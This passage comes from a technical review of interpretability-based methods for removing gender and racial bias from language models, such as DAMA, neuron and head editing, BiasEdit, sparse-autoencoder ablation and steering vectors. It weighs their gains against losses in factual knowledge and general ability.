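The layer's output is a weighted sum of its feedforward vectors, so it loses its part along b on every prompt. Suppose the outputs have just two numbers, b is (0.6, 0.8), and a positive amount along b pushes the model towards "she" (all the numbers are invented):

| Word in the prompt | Output before | Amount along b | Output after |
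|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| guard | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| actress | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | (0.8, −0.6) |

For "nurse", the component along b is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and subtracting 2b = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6). After the edit, the layer treats "nurse" and "guard" alike, as intended. But "actress" differs from "nurse" only by lying further along b, so the layer no longer distinguishes them either. The edit preserves factual gender only to the extent that the model represents it in other directions.

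In LLaMA 7B, the projection removes 256 of 4,096 directions in each of the nine edited layers. Limisiewicz and colleagues hoped to protect factual gender by leaving words such as "actress" out of the prompts they used to find those directions. Leaving them out can't help if bias and factual gender share directions.

### Gains and costs

They tested the edited models on professions they had held back. Each cell shows the value before and after the edit.

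| Model | Stereotype coefficient | Factual coefficient | WinoBias gap (points) | WinoBias accuracy | Perplexity | Accuracy on easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 40.3 → 31.5 | 59.1% → 57.3% | 26.1 → 28.9 | 69.1% → 68.3% |
| 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 35.7 → 31.1 | 70.5% → 66.4% | 19.8 → 21.0 | 70.6% → 70.3% |
| 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 36.0 → 26.7 | 71.0% → 63.7% | 20.5 → 19.6 | 72.9% → 71.6% |
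| 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 35.7 → 27.2 | 73.3% → 71.1% | 19.5 → 20.1 | 73.9% → 67.7% |

In the 7B model, the stereotype disappeared from these prompts, but so did 88% of the correct link between a word's meaning and the pronoun. The larger models lost less of both. The 13B model lost 45% of its stereotype coefficient and 37% of its factual one, and the 65B model lost 26% and 21%. We would expect such similar declines if stereotypes and facts largely share directions in these layers.

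The coefficients don't show how the edit balanced the pronouns. Before the edit, the 7B model gave "she" a 39% probability and "he" 4% after "The nurse laughed because". Afterwards, each had about 5%, so their combined probability fell from 43% to 10%. After "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" fell from 54% to 9%, and "of" became the most likely next word. The regression uses the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities, so a model that simply avoids pronouns gets smaller coefficients of both kinds.

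The improvement also carried over poorly to other tests. The 7B model's stereotype coefficient fell to zero, but its WinoBias gap shrank by only about a fifth, and its StereoSet stereotype score fell only from 71.9 to 69.3. DAMA acts late in the network, on the last token before the pronoun, and Guo and colleagues found that when facts are edited, changes near the output tend to work in one format but not in others.

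Part of the WinoBias result isn't an improvement, because the 13B and 30B models narrowed the gap by getting worse at both stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and much worse at the stereotyped ones, which are easier. We can calculate the accuracy on each type from the average and the gap, assuming the two types count equally. The 30B model fell from 89% to 77% on the stereotyped sentences and from 53% to 50% on the anti-stereotyped ones, which narrowed its gap by more than nine points. In the 7B and 65B models, accuracy on the anti-stereotyped sentences rose by two to three points.

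Limisiewicz and colleagues conclude that the larger models keep their general performance. That is a fair conclusion for the 13B model, but the 65B model lost 6.2 points on the easy science questions and 4.0 on the hard ones, and its stereotype coefficient fell less than any other model's.

They also compared DAMA with two other ways of changing the same nine layers of the 7B model, both trained to predict a random pronoun. MEMIT, the fact-editing method related to ROME, hardly changed the bias. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small added matrix alongside each original one, lowered the stereotype coefficient to 0.144 and kept the factual one at 0.261, so it was more selective than DAMA. It also did better on StereoSet (62.9). But perplexity doubled to 51.1, and accuracy on a test of science and common knowledge fell from 57.2% to 45.6%. They tested only one LoRA setting, and a gentler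 one might have done less damage.

The researchers don't report applying the projection to other parts of the network, such as the early layers that tracing also identified. They varied how many layers to edit but always started at about the same layer, so the results don't show that layers 21 to 29 are the best place to edit.

### Keeping factual gender

In *Dual Debiasing*, the same three researchers, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), addressed the loss of factual gender with a later method, 2DAMA. They added prompts about 13 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". They then measured how strongly each direction that DAMA would remove varies with the stereotype and with factual gender, and kept the directions in which factual gender dominates.

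In Llama 2 13B, factual gender depended strongly on a few directions, while the stereotype was spread over hundreds. In layer 26, for example, 2DAMA kept 12 directions and removed 712, which eliminated 99.6% of the layer's covariance with the stereotype but also 69.4% of its covariance with factual gender. Across the 12 edited layers, the loss of covariance with factual gender ranged from 54% to 69%. So the two signals are partly separable, but most of the factual signal is in directions that also carry the stereotype.

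The next table shows how much of each coefficient was left after the edit, as a share of its original value.

| Model | Stereotype left, DAMA | Factual left, DAMA | Stereotype left, 2DAMA | Factual left, 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 66% | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | 41% | 50% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26% | 27% | 53% | 63% |

2DAMA preserved more factual gender information in two of the three models, mostly because it was a weaker edit that also left more of the stereotype. It was only slightly more selective. In every model, an edit that removed about half of the stereotype also removed more than a third of the factual gender information.

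In Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA removed about 99% of the linear stereotype signal from the outputs of 12 feedforward layers, but the model kept nearly half of its stereotype coefficient. The remaining bias must influence the pronoun through other parts of the model, such as attention heads and the layers that 2DAMA doesn't edit, or in a form that covariance doesn't capture.

Factual gender matters more in languages that mark it on nouns and articles. Limisiewicz and colleagues also edited ALMA-R, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for translation, and tested its translations of English sentences about professions. In Czech, 2DAMA reduced the accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped cases from 26.3 to 18.0 points. But the gap between masculine and feminine professions grew from 2.1 to 14.6 points, so the model became worse at women's job titles relative to men's. With a setting that preserves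 more factual gender, the two gaps were 22.4 and 7.2 points. Translations into Czech also matched the reference translations less closely, scoring 49.9 instead of 53.8 on a 100-point scale.

An edit made with German prompts reduced the stereotype gap in Czech to 15.1 points. This is surprising because Gamboa and colleagues found that any two languages share only a minority of their top bias neurons. But different neurons can write in the same direction, and a projection removes that direction whichever neurons are active.

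### Neurons that every task needs

Editing individual neurons would be more selective if some were specific to gender. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, looked for such neurons in Llama-7B by comparing the prompts "The nurse is a", which the model tends to continue with "woman", and "The guard is a", which it tends to continue with "man".

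They found several "gender neurons". The logit lens shows that one in layer 20 promotes "herself", "mother" and "woman" and suppresses "himself" and "son". Its activation was 1.09 for the nurse and −0.03 for the guard. They also split attention heads into smaller units. One unit in head 7 of layer 18 promotes female words when its activation is negative and male words when it is positive. Its activation was −0.41 for the nurse and 0.38 for the guard.

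*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports a neuron in layer 19 whose top words are all professions. Its activation was 3.39 after "A woman works as a" and 0.14 after "A man works as a".

The search also returned "general neurons" in the first few layers, which are active at the marker that opens every text, before the model has read any words. They can't carry information about nurses, yet two of them were among the ten most important neurons for gender across 1,000 test sentences. When Yu and Ananiadou set just those two to zero, accuracy on reading comprehension fell from 63.5% to 31.5%, and accuracy on arithmetic fell from 51.9% to 7.5%. For "3+5=", the model answered 1 instead of 8, because the activation of a later neuron that promotes "eight" had dropped from 3.79 to 0.48.

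A neuron may therefore score high in a search for bias only because the model can't do much without it. To avoid choosing such neurons, Yu and Ananiadou start with 150 candidates, discard those that act at the opening marker, and test how zeroing each of the others affects both gender preferences and arithmetic. They then edit 50 neurons. For comparison, they also edit 50 neurons chosen in simpler ways, and fine-tune the model with LoRA on 1,000 sentences that reverse its preferences ("The nurse is a man").

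| Llama-7B | StereoSet combined score (higher is better) | Gender difference on WinoGender (lower is better) | Reading accuracy | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| Yu and Ananiadou's selection | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Chosen with the logit lens | 59.1 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Chosen by largest activation | 62.8 | 1.16 | 31.5% | 7.2% |
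| Chosen by effect on the output and on later neurons | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |

Of the five edits, the one with the highest StereoSet score left a model that can barely read or add, and a study that reported only StereoSet would have ranked it best. Nadeem and colleagues designed the combined score to expose this kind of damage, but a model can still rate a sensible sentence as more likely than a nonsensical one long after it has lost more demanding abilities.

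Editing the neurons Yu and Ananiadou selected did no measurable harm, but it also reduced bias less than fine-tuning did (15% versus 34% on WinoGender). In Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama, fine-tuning again reduced bias more. It lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on reading but by 5.5 points on science questions. Without a comparison at equal strength, we can't tell whether the neuron edit is safer or just smaller. Yu and Ananiadou also don't test sentences such as "The actress said that".

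### Fine-tuning ten heads

Zeroing and projecting can only remove information from a model. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) instead located heads in GPT-2 small and retrained them. They used three search methods, including the one Vig and colleagues used, which swaps activations, and a new one that learns which heads to swap while changing the rest of the output as little as possible. Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods.

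They then fine-tuned only those heads on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They separately fine-tuned ten random heads in the same way, a control that few bias studies include. The figures are percentage changes from the original model, averaged over five runs. Higher is better except for perplexity.

| Parts fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs (gender) | WinoBias | Prompts used in the search | Rise in perplexity |
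|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 44.2 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| Ten heads found by the new method | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 17.5 |
| Ten heads found by swapping | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 16.6 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 17.0 |

On CrowS-Pairs, only retraining the located heads gave a significant improvement, and retraining the heads found by the new method lowered the stereotype score from 0.58 to 0.55. On WinoBias, retraining the located heads did no better than retraining random heads, and the significant gains came from retraining the whole model or all of the last four attention layers. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the two tests measure different kinds of gender bias, one more explicit than the other, which the model may handle in different components.

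Retraining the whole model raised perplexity far more than retraining ten heads, but retraining ten random heads raised it as much as retraining ten well-chosen ones. The smaller increase therefore came from changing fewer weights, and achieving it doesn't require knowing where the bias is.

### BiasEdit

BiasEdit, in which Xu and colleagues trained small networks to produce weight changes, has the strongest headline results of these methods. It lowered the gender stereotype score in four models from between 65 and 73 to between 46 and 50. Ordinary fine-tuning on gender-swapped text, which they tried only on GPT-2 medium, lowered the score from 65.6 to 63.3 and barely changed the language score.

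BiasEdit reduced bias but harmed performance more in the larger models. In Llama 3 8B, the language score fell from 95.8 to 82.4 on the gender sentences and by 10 to 12 points on those about race and religion. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%. Xu and colleagues report little to no effect on general ability, which fits the other three models better.

The evaluation also favors the method. At test time, the networks compute a new weight change from each batch of test sentences instead of making one permanent edit, and the reported scores are averages over the resulting models. So each edit appears to be tested on the same sentences used to compute it. The results show that a late feedforward layer can be adjusted to balance a known list of stereotypes, but they are weaker evidence about stereotypes nobody has listed.

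Xu and colleagues got mixed results when they replaced the key words in the test sentences with synonyms. In Mistral-7B, the edit had removed the gender stereotype for the original words, but it introduced one for their synonyms, moving the score from a nearly neutral 48.2 to 58.2.

### Do other biases get worse?

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested how trying to reduce one bias affects others. They applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The methods were BiasEdit, instructions in the prompt, and two ways of removing a bias direction from the activations. Each of the 160 runs targeted one bias (gender, race, religion or profession), and they then measured all four, which gave 480 checks on untargeted biases.

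The combined StereoSet score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of the runs, and got significantly worse for untargeted biases in 31.5% of the checks. Edits aimed at race lowered the score for race by an average of 1.7 points and the score for profession by 3.2. BiasEdit was the most successful at reducing the targeted stereotype score, which it did in 72.5% of its runs, but its results also varied the most.

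Chand and colleagues attribute these results to the way models entangle gender, race and religion, but a simpler explanation may be that the edits disrupt the model in general. The combined score falls whenever the language score falls, so an edit that damages the model will lower the combined score for every bias, even if the model becomes no more stereotyped. Some runs did reduce the targeted stereotype and strengthen another, but any disturbance will push some stereotype scores up and others down. Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations, but it also had the fewest test items, with only 78, so a single item changes its score by 1.3 points. To show that the biases are entangled, we would need to compare these edits with equally strong edits unrelated to bias.

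Ordinary fine-tuning also has such side effects. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (*Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, 2026) trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to prefer the correct answers to BBQ's gender questions, using a standard method that rewards one answer over another. They then tested the models on BBQ's other kinds of bias.

Overall accuracy rose for every kind of bias in every model. But on the questions with too little context, where the right answer is "unknown", accuracy for physical appearance fell in all three models (p < 0.001). In Llama it also fell for sexual orientation and disability. The overall figures don't show these drops because accuracy on the questions with enough context rose so much, by an average of 26% in Mistral, 11% in Llama and 5% in Qwen.

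The larger gains on questions with enough context suggest that training made the models more likely to name a person, which would raise accuracy when the text identifies someone and lower it when it doesn't. This can't fully explain the results, since average accuracy on questions with too little context also rose slightly. Because Paraschou and colleagues report accuracy but not whether the errors followed the stereotype, we don't know whether the models now choose the stereotyped person more often or just guess more.

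Side effects on other biases therefore give no reason to prefer either fine-tuning or editing located components over the other. No study has compared the two methods when both reduce the targeted bias by the same amount.

### Editing the same model again

A developer who removes gender bias from a model may later want to remove another bias, but none of the studies of gender editing reports what happens when the same model is then edited for a second bias. The direct evidence on repeated edits comes from studies of editing facts. Xu and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 on the subject, one by Gu and colleagues on harm to general abilities, and one by Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli on the "gradual and catastrophic forgetting" that follows editing at scale.

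Simple geometry suggests that the losses from projections like DAMA's add up. If correcting each kind of bias removes 256 of a layer's 4,096 output directions, correcting five kinds could remove up to 1,280, or 31% of the directions the layer can write to.

A later edit can also disturb an earlier one. In the two-dimensional example, the layer's output after the gender edit was (0.8, −0.6), which has no part along the gender direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a second edit, for another bias, removes the direction (1, 0). The output becomes (0, −0.6), and its amount along the gender direction is −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48. The layer now pushes towards "he" for the nurse, the guard and the actress.

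Removing both directions in a single step avoids this second problem. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that combined edits are practical, at least for their method. Networks trained on gender, race and religion together reduced each bias about as well as networks trained on only one of them. With combined training, Llama 3's language score fell somewhat more for gender (13.4 points instead of 11.0) and much less for race (11.8 instead of 20.8).

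## Can a stereotype be removed while the model still recognises social groups?

A language model needs to associate "Maria" with women, because it is usually a woman's name, to choose the right pronouns and the right word endings when translating into Spanish. But the name shouldn't make the model more likely to predict that Maria is the secretary. An edit that removes both associations gets rid of the stereotype but also removes gender information the model needs, as DAMA largely did in LLaMA 7B.

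Switching off neurons carries the same risk. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) wrote matching prompts about stereotypes ("The nurse identifies as") and facts ("The sister identifies as"). They then zeroed the 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to the stereotyped answers. On the stereotype prompts, the stereotyped answer's share of the total probability of feminine, masculine and neutral answers fell from 67.7% to 47.0%. On the factual prompts, the correct answer's share fell from 91.5% to 79.9%. The edit weakened the stereotype more than the factual knowledge, but a test with only stereotype prompts would not have shown the loss of knowledge.

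The same overlap appeared among edges. In one case, the edges that produced stereotyped answers were enough to reproduce the model's full performance on a set of factual prompts.

### Acting on the state instead of the components

If twenty neurons each add 0.05 to the residual stream along the same direction, zeroing one of them leaves 95% of the total, whereas subtracting the component along that direction removes all of it. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* gives a reason to think stereotypes also come from many small contributions. Zeroing any one of its highest-ranked attention, feedforward or embedding features lowered the likelihood of stereotyped text by at most 2.38%, and by 0.03% or less on average.

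There are two common ways to find a direction. One is to subtract the model's average state on one group from its average state on another. The other is to use the features of a sparse autoencoder. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ, then

state ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Ablating feature 2 means subtracting f₂d₂ from the state, whichever neurons and heads produced it. If one feature stands for "woman's name" and another for "job that women do", we could ablate the second and keep the first. Whether models separate the two this cleanly has to be tested.

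### Names, professions and degrees

Shan and Mueller, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested this on Google's Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt lists eight words and asks the model to write a label after each one. There are five tasks:

- give each name a race, or a gender, where the model should use what it knows about names;
- give each profession a race, or a gender, where any consistent answer is a stereotype;
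- give each profession a level of education, where some answers are more accurate than others.

The lists draw on 400 names, 50 for each combination of four races and two genders, and on 41 professions.

To choose features, they compared two scores. Attribution estimates how much a feature contributes to the label the model writes:

effect = log p(label) − log p(label with the feature at zero)

Correlation measures how closely a feature's activation follows a label such as "Female" across many words. Like a probe, it may pick up information that the model doesn't use. Attribution can pick out features that have a large effect on the answer but aren't specific to any group. For each method, Shan and Mueller set the 100 highest-scoring features in each layer to zero.

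They measured skew with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's answers with a reference distribution:

skew = sum over labels of P(label) × log₂(P(label) / R(label))

P is the share of the model's answers that use a label, and R is the share that label should have. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its figures fit base 2. For gender, R is one half for each label. If the model calls nurses female three times out of four, the skew is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5) ≈ 0.19. If it always calls them female, the skew is 1, the maximum. With four races, the maximum is 2, and a model that divides its answers evenly between two of them scores 1.

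| Features removed | Chosen by | Accuracy on names | Skew on professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (race) | – | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race, from names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race, from names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race, from professions | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Race, from professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| None (gender) | – | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender, from names | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
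| Gender, from names | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Gender, from professions | Attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Gender, from professions | Correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 |

In the best result for race, the skew fell by 34% and accuracy on names fell by two points. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition depend on independent mechanisms. The race result supports this for one prompt format, although the effect varied by occupation. The skew fell by 1.27 for engineers and 1.45 for sheriffs but rose by 0.36 for janitors.

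The gender result is much weaker. The average over 41 professions fell from 0.686 to 0.644. If every profession were equally skewed, this would mean that the model gave a profession its usual gender 93% of the time instead of 94%. Most professions didn't change at all, and nearly the whole fall came from cooks, CEOs and supervisors, which improved by 0.54 to 0.59 each. An edit that changes so little can easily preserve accuracy on names.

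Results on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences with ambiguous-looking pronouns, are more encouraging. In 240 of them, the correct answer goes against the occupation's usual gender. Removing the gender–profession attribution features raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%, while accuracy on the other 480 barely changed (the reported totals imply a drop from about 83% to 82%). But removing the correlation features raised accuracy on the same 240 sentences to 78.6%, even though it had slightly increased the skew on professions. Because different sets of features gave such similar gains, we would want a comparison with removing random features, which Shan and Mueller don't report.

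### What the removed features respond to

The attribution features with the largest effects respond to dates and numbers, programming syntax, and technical or scientific language, not to names or groups. Shan and Mueller interpret them as markers of formal language that the model associates with competence and, through competence, with certain groups.

I find it at least as plausible that the features for code and numbers could help the model format its answer. The prompts demand exactly eight lines in a fixed format, with a hyphen between word and label. Shan and Mueller use higher perplexity as a sign of untidy formatting. Removing the gender–profession attribution features raised the perplexity of the output by 70.5%, compared with only 3.4% for the best race edit.

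The results also depend on whether the label comes before or after the word. When the label came first, every race edit increased the skew and substantially lowered accuracy on names. Gender edits still reduced the skew but made the model worse at recognising names. If an edit can reduce stereotypes without harming recognition only when the label comes second, it would be hard to rely on in ordinary text.

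### Prior collapse

For education, removing correlation features worked better instead, lowering the divergence from 1.692 to 1.172, while removing attribution features raised it to 2.969. Here R is the actual distribution of degrees in each profession, according to US labour statistics, so a model scores better by matching the real differences between professions than by ignoring them.

After the attribution edit, the model answered "Bachelor" for almost everything, which Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. It had assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time, but after the edit it always assigned them a bachelor's. For counsellors, it went from answering master's 75% of the time to answering bachelor's 86% of the time. If the true split for a profession were half and half, moving from 75/25 to 100/0 would raise the divergence from 0.19 to 1.

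This suggests why the better method depends on the bias. Attribution finds the features that drive the model's choice of label. When the model picks a race for an engineer, those features reflect a stereotype, which we want to remove. When it picks a degree for a counsellor, they largely reflect knowledge of what the job requires, and without them the model falls back on the most common answer. Features found by correlation vary with the label but don't necessarily drive the choice, so removing them made the predictions depend less on the job without reducing them to the most common answer.

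The explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for why removing correlation features made the race skew worse. Removing the features that scored highly by both methods increased that skew the most. Removing those found on names raised it from 0.910 to 1.784, so the model assigned almost every profession a single race.

Even the successful education edit is less accurate than its score suggests. Before the edit, the model always gave lawyers a doctoral degree, the category that includes the American law degree. Afterwards it did so only 43% of the time, and otherwise gave them bachelor's or master's degrees. Edits aimed at other biases also harmed the model's knowledge of education levels. For example, removing the gender–profession attribution features lowered the gender skew by 3.5% but raised the education divergence by 34%.

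### A feature that mixes identity with stigma

Sometimes a single feature responds to both a social group and stereotypes about it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for features in two Gemma-2 models that predict whether a hospital patient is Black. The strongest one responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

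The feature also affects the model's judgement. When Ahsan and Wallace increased its activation and asked whether a patient might become belligerent, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Increasing the activation of a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the 2B model and raised it by 9 in the 9B model.

Setting the "Black" feature to zero reduced bias in a simple task. When the 2B model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black before the edit and 46% after it, compared with 64% when the prompt warned against stereotypes. On tasks that used real clinical notes, the edit didn't reliably reduce bias.

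Erasing race altogether would also be the wrong goal in medicine. Uterine fibroids are more common among Black women, and Ahsan and Wallace warn that forcing equal predictions can make a model ignore relevant clinical information. They want to remove the use of race only where it has no bearing on the patient.

### Race and gender in job applications

The goal is simpler for a hiring decision because the candidate's race and gender should make no difference. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied only the name and pronouns, and every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

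The four open models the researchers edited showed average racial gaps of about two points or less with a bare prompt. When the researchers added Meta's name, locations and published description of its culture, the instructions that had seemed to work were no longer enough, and the gaps grew to as much as 11.6 points. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones, and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' states as follows.

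1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios and average its states, separately for Black and white people and for men and women.
2. In each layer, subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, then scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint b.
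4. While the model reads a résumé, move the state at every token and layer to that midpoint:

new state = state − (state · u − b) u

If the two groups averaged 4 and 2 along the gender direction (invented numbers), the edit would move every candidate to the midpoint, 3, including one who started at 3.7. Plain ablation would move them all to 0, far from either group's normal values. In early trials, plain ablation worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

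The next table shows the share of candidates the models chose to interview when given the Meta description, averaged over the four instructions, and the edit's effect on scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | White / Black before | White / Black after | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% / 45.5% | 33.2% / 32.7% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% / 80.7% | 79.5% / 79.1% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
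| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% / 85.1% | 86.5% / 86.9% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% / 58.6% | 66.9% / 67.1% | 73.2% → 69.5% |

The racial gap almost vanished in all four. The edit worked on real résumés even though the directions came from invented scenarios. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college such as Howard or at a mostly white university such as Georgetown. In that test, Mistral's gap fell from 7.6 points to 1.0. According to Karvonen and Marks, earlier work by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and carried over poorly to new prompts.

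Besides closing the gap, the edit made Gemma-3 12B accept more candidates of both races than it had previously accepted of the favoured one. With one prompt that instructed it to accept only the top 10%, its acceptance rate rose from 56% to 80%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but equal treatment doesn't require a more lenient standard. This model's MMLU score also fell the most.

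The gender results are less clear. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit barely changed the typical size of the gap, ignoring its direction. The gap averaged over the four instructions fell from 2.6 points to 0.7, but gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in that average. The edited model favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 with another.

Karvonen and Marks say they want to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, without necessarily erasing the concepts. They don't test whether the edited models still recognise a woman's name or connect "actress" with "she". An employer could accept some loss of these abilities when the model screens résumés, because the edit doesn't change the weights and needn't be used for other tasks.

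### Steering only when a classifier detects bias

A general assistant needs to recognise gender for some tasks, so it would help to intervene only when a stereotype is about to affect the answer. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a linear classifier that reads the model's state at the last token of the prompt. The method adds a fixed vector to that state only if the classifier gives less than a 50% probability that the state is unbiased.

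To get the vector, Li and colleagues took 110 questions from BBQ and wrote each one twice, once followed by the stereotyped answer and once by "not enough information". The vector is the average difference between the model's states for the two versions. They apply it in a single layer, between 13 and 15 depending on the model.

| Model | BBQ accuracy, unmodified | Vector always on | Vector only when triggered |
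|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |

The classifier accounts for most of the difference. A model that always replied "unknown" would score 50% on BBQ. Some of the always-on results are close to that, as we would expect from a vector that pushes towards "not enough information" whatever the text says. With the classifier, Llama 3 got 90% of the questions right, so it must still have named the right person in most cases where the text identified one. On the questions with too little context, its bias score fell from 13.6 to 1.5.

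But Li and colleagues trained the classifier on four fifths of a dataset that included every BBQ question, and they also used BBQ to derive the vector and choose the layer. The results on other tests are more modest. On CrowS-Pairs, the preference for stereotyped sentences fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points across the six models, including from 67.8% to 66.8% in Llama 3. On UNQOVER, another set of questions that don't give enough information to answer them, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 58.0%.

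General ability barely fell, losing at most 0.4 points on MMLU. The classifier's training data included MMLU questions, so it may have learned not to trigger the edit on them, but results on science questions from outside the training data also barely changed. The edit does no harm when the classifier doesn't trigger it, but any bias the classifier misses goes uncorrected. Li and colleagues note that a linear classifier may miss more complex biases.

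### Side effects of turning features up

The doubts about steering with features go back to Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). The study tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or politics, by adding different amounts of each to the model's state. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed when the amount was between −5 and 5 on the study's scale, but it dropped sharply outside that range.

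Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example in the appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering* using the unfinished sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model wrote continuations with both "he" and "she". With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" set to 5, it wrote "she" and explained that most nurses are women. At 12, it no longer mentioned the nurse and wrote about men in elementary teaching.

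On BBQ, moving that feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although its label suggests neither. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than the immigration feature did (21.6% compared with 3.9%). The researchers had chosen features by the text that activates them, and concluded that this doesn't reliably predict how a feature affects the output. Shan and Mueller later measured this gap between correlation and attribution.

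Some side effects were beneficial. Steering with a feature for presenting multiple perspectives reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on BBQ. Prompting also had side effects, as prompts about abortion shifted the model's answers on immigration. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that turning up a feature to make Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests also lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning.

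### Directions compared with whole components

The hiring edit removed most of a large bias in two models and lowered their MMLU accuracy by half a point or less, while Gamboa and colleagues' neuron edit lowered Llama's general accuracy by ten points. This doesn't establish that directions are a better target than neurons, because the two studies used different models, biases and tests. The neuron edit also zeroed its targets, and zeroing directions broke Gemma-3 when Karvonen and Marks tried it. DAMA removes directions too, but it lost factual gender information, because a direction is only as selective as the examples used to define it.

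*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that steering reduced dialect bias more than LoRA fine-tuning did on every measure in six models, while largely preserving fluency in standard English. On one of those measures, steering reduced the bias by between 7% and 21%, so most of it remained.

None of these studies compares directions or features with whole heads or neurons in one model while reducing the same stereotype by the same amount. We also can't combine Shan and Mueller's results with those of Veloso and Schütze. Shan and Mueller counted correct labels, and a model can keep choosing the right label while giving it a much lower probability. Veloso and Schütze measured probabilities, so their results would show such a drop. Veloso and Schütze also used Llama and Olmo, and Shan and Mueller found that the existing sparse autoencoders for Llama gave attribution scores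 too low to use.

Gemma-2-9B would be a practical model for the missing experiment because it already has usable autoencoders. Researchers could run the *GKnow* prompts on it and remove features, a mean-difference direction, neurons and heads in turn, adjusting each edit until it weakened the stereotype by the same amount. They could then compare the loss on "The sister identifies as" to see which edit best preserves the model's knowledge of gender, and repeat the test with random directions and components to see how much the result depends on choosing the right target.

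## Can a bias remain inside a model whose answers look fair?

An edited model can do better on a bias test and still keep the association that caused its bias. The association may reappear when someone asks a different kind of question or trains the model a little more, or it may reach the output through components the edit didn't change. Researchers ran into this problem before today's language models existed, when they tried to remove gender bias from word vectors.

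### Debiased word vectors

A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word, learned so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector lies along the direction from "she" to "he". They removed that part from the vector of every word that isn't gendered by definition, much as DAMA later removed directions from feedforward layers. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

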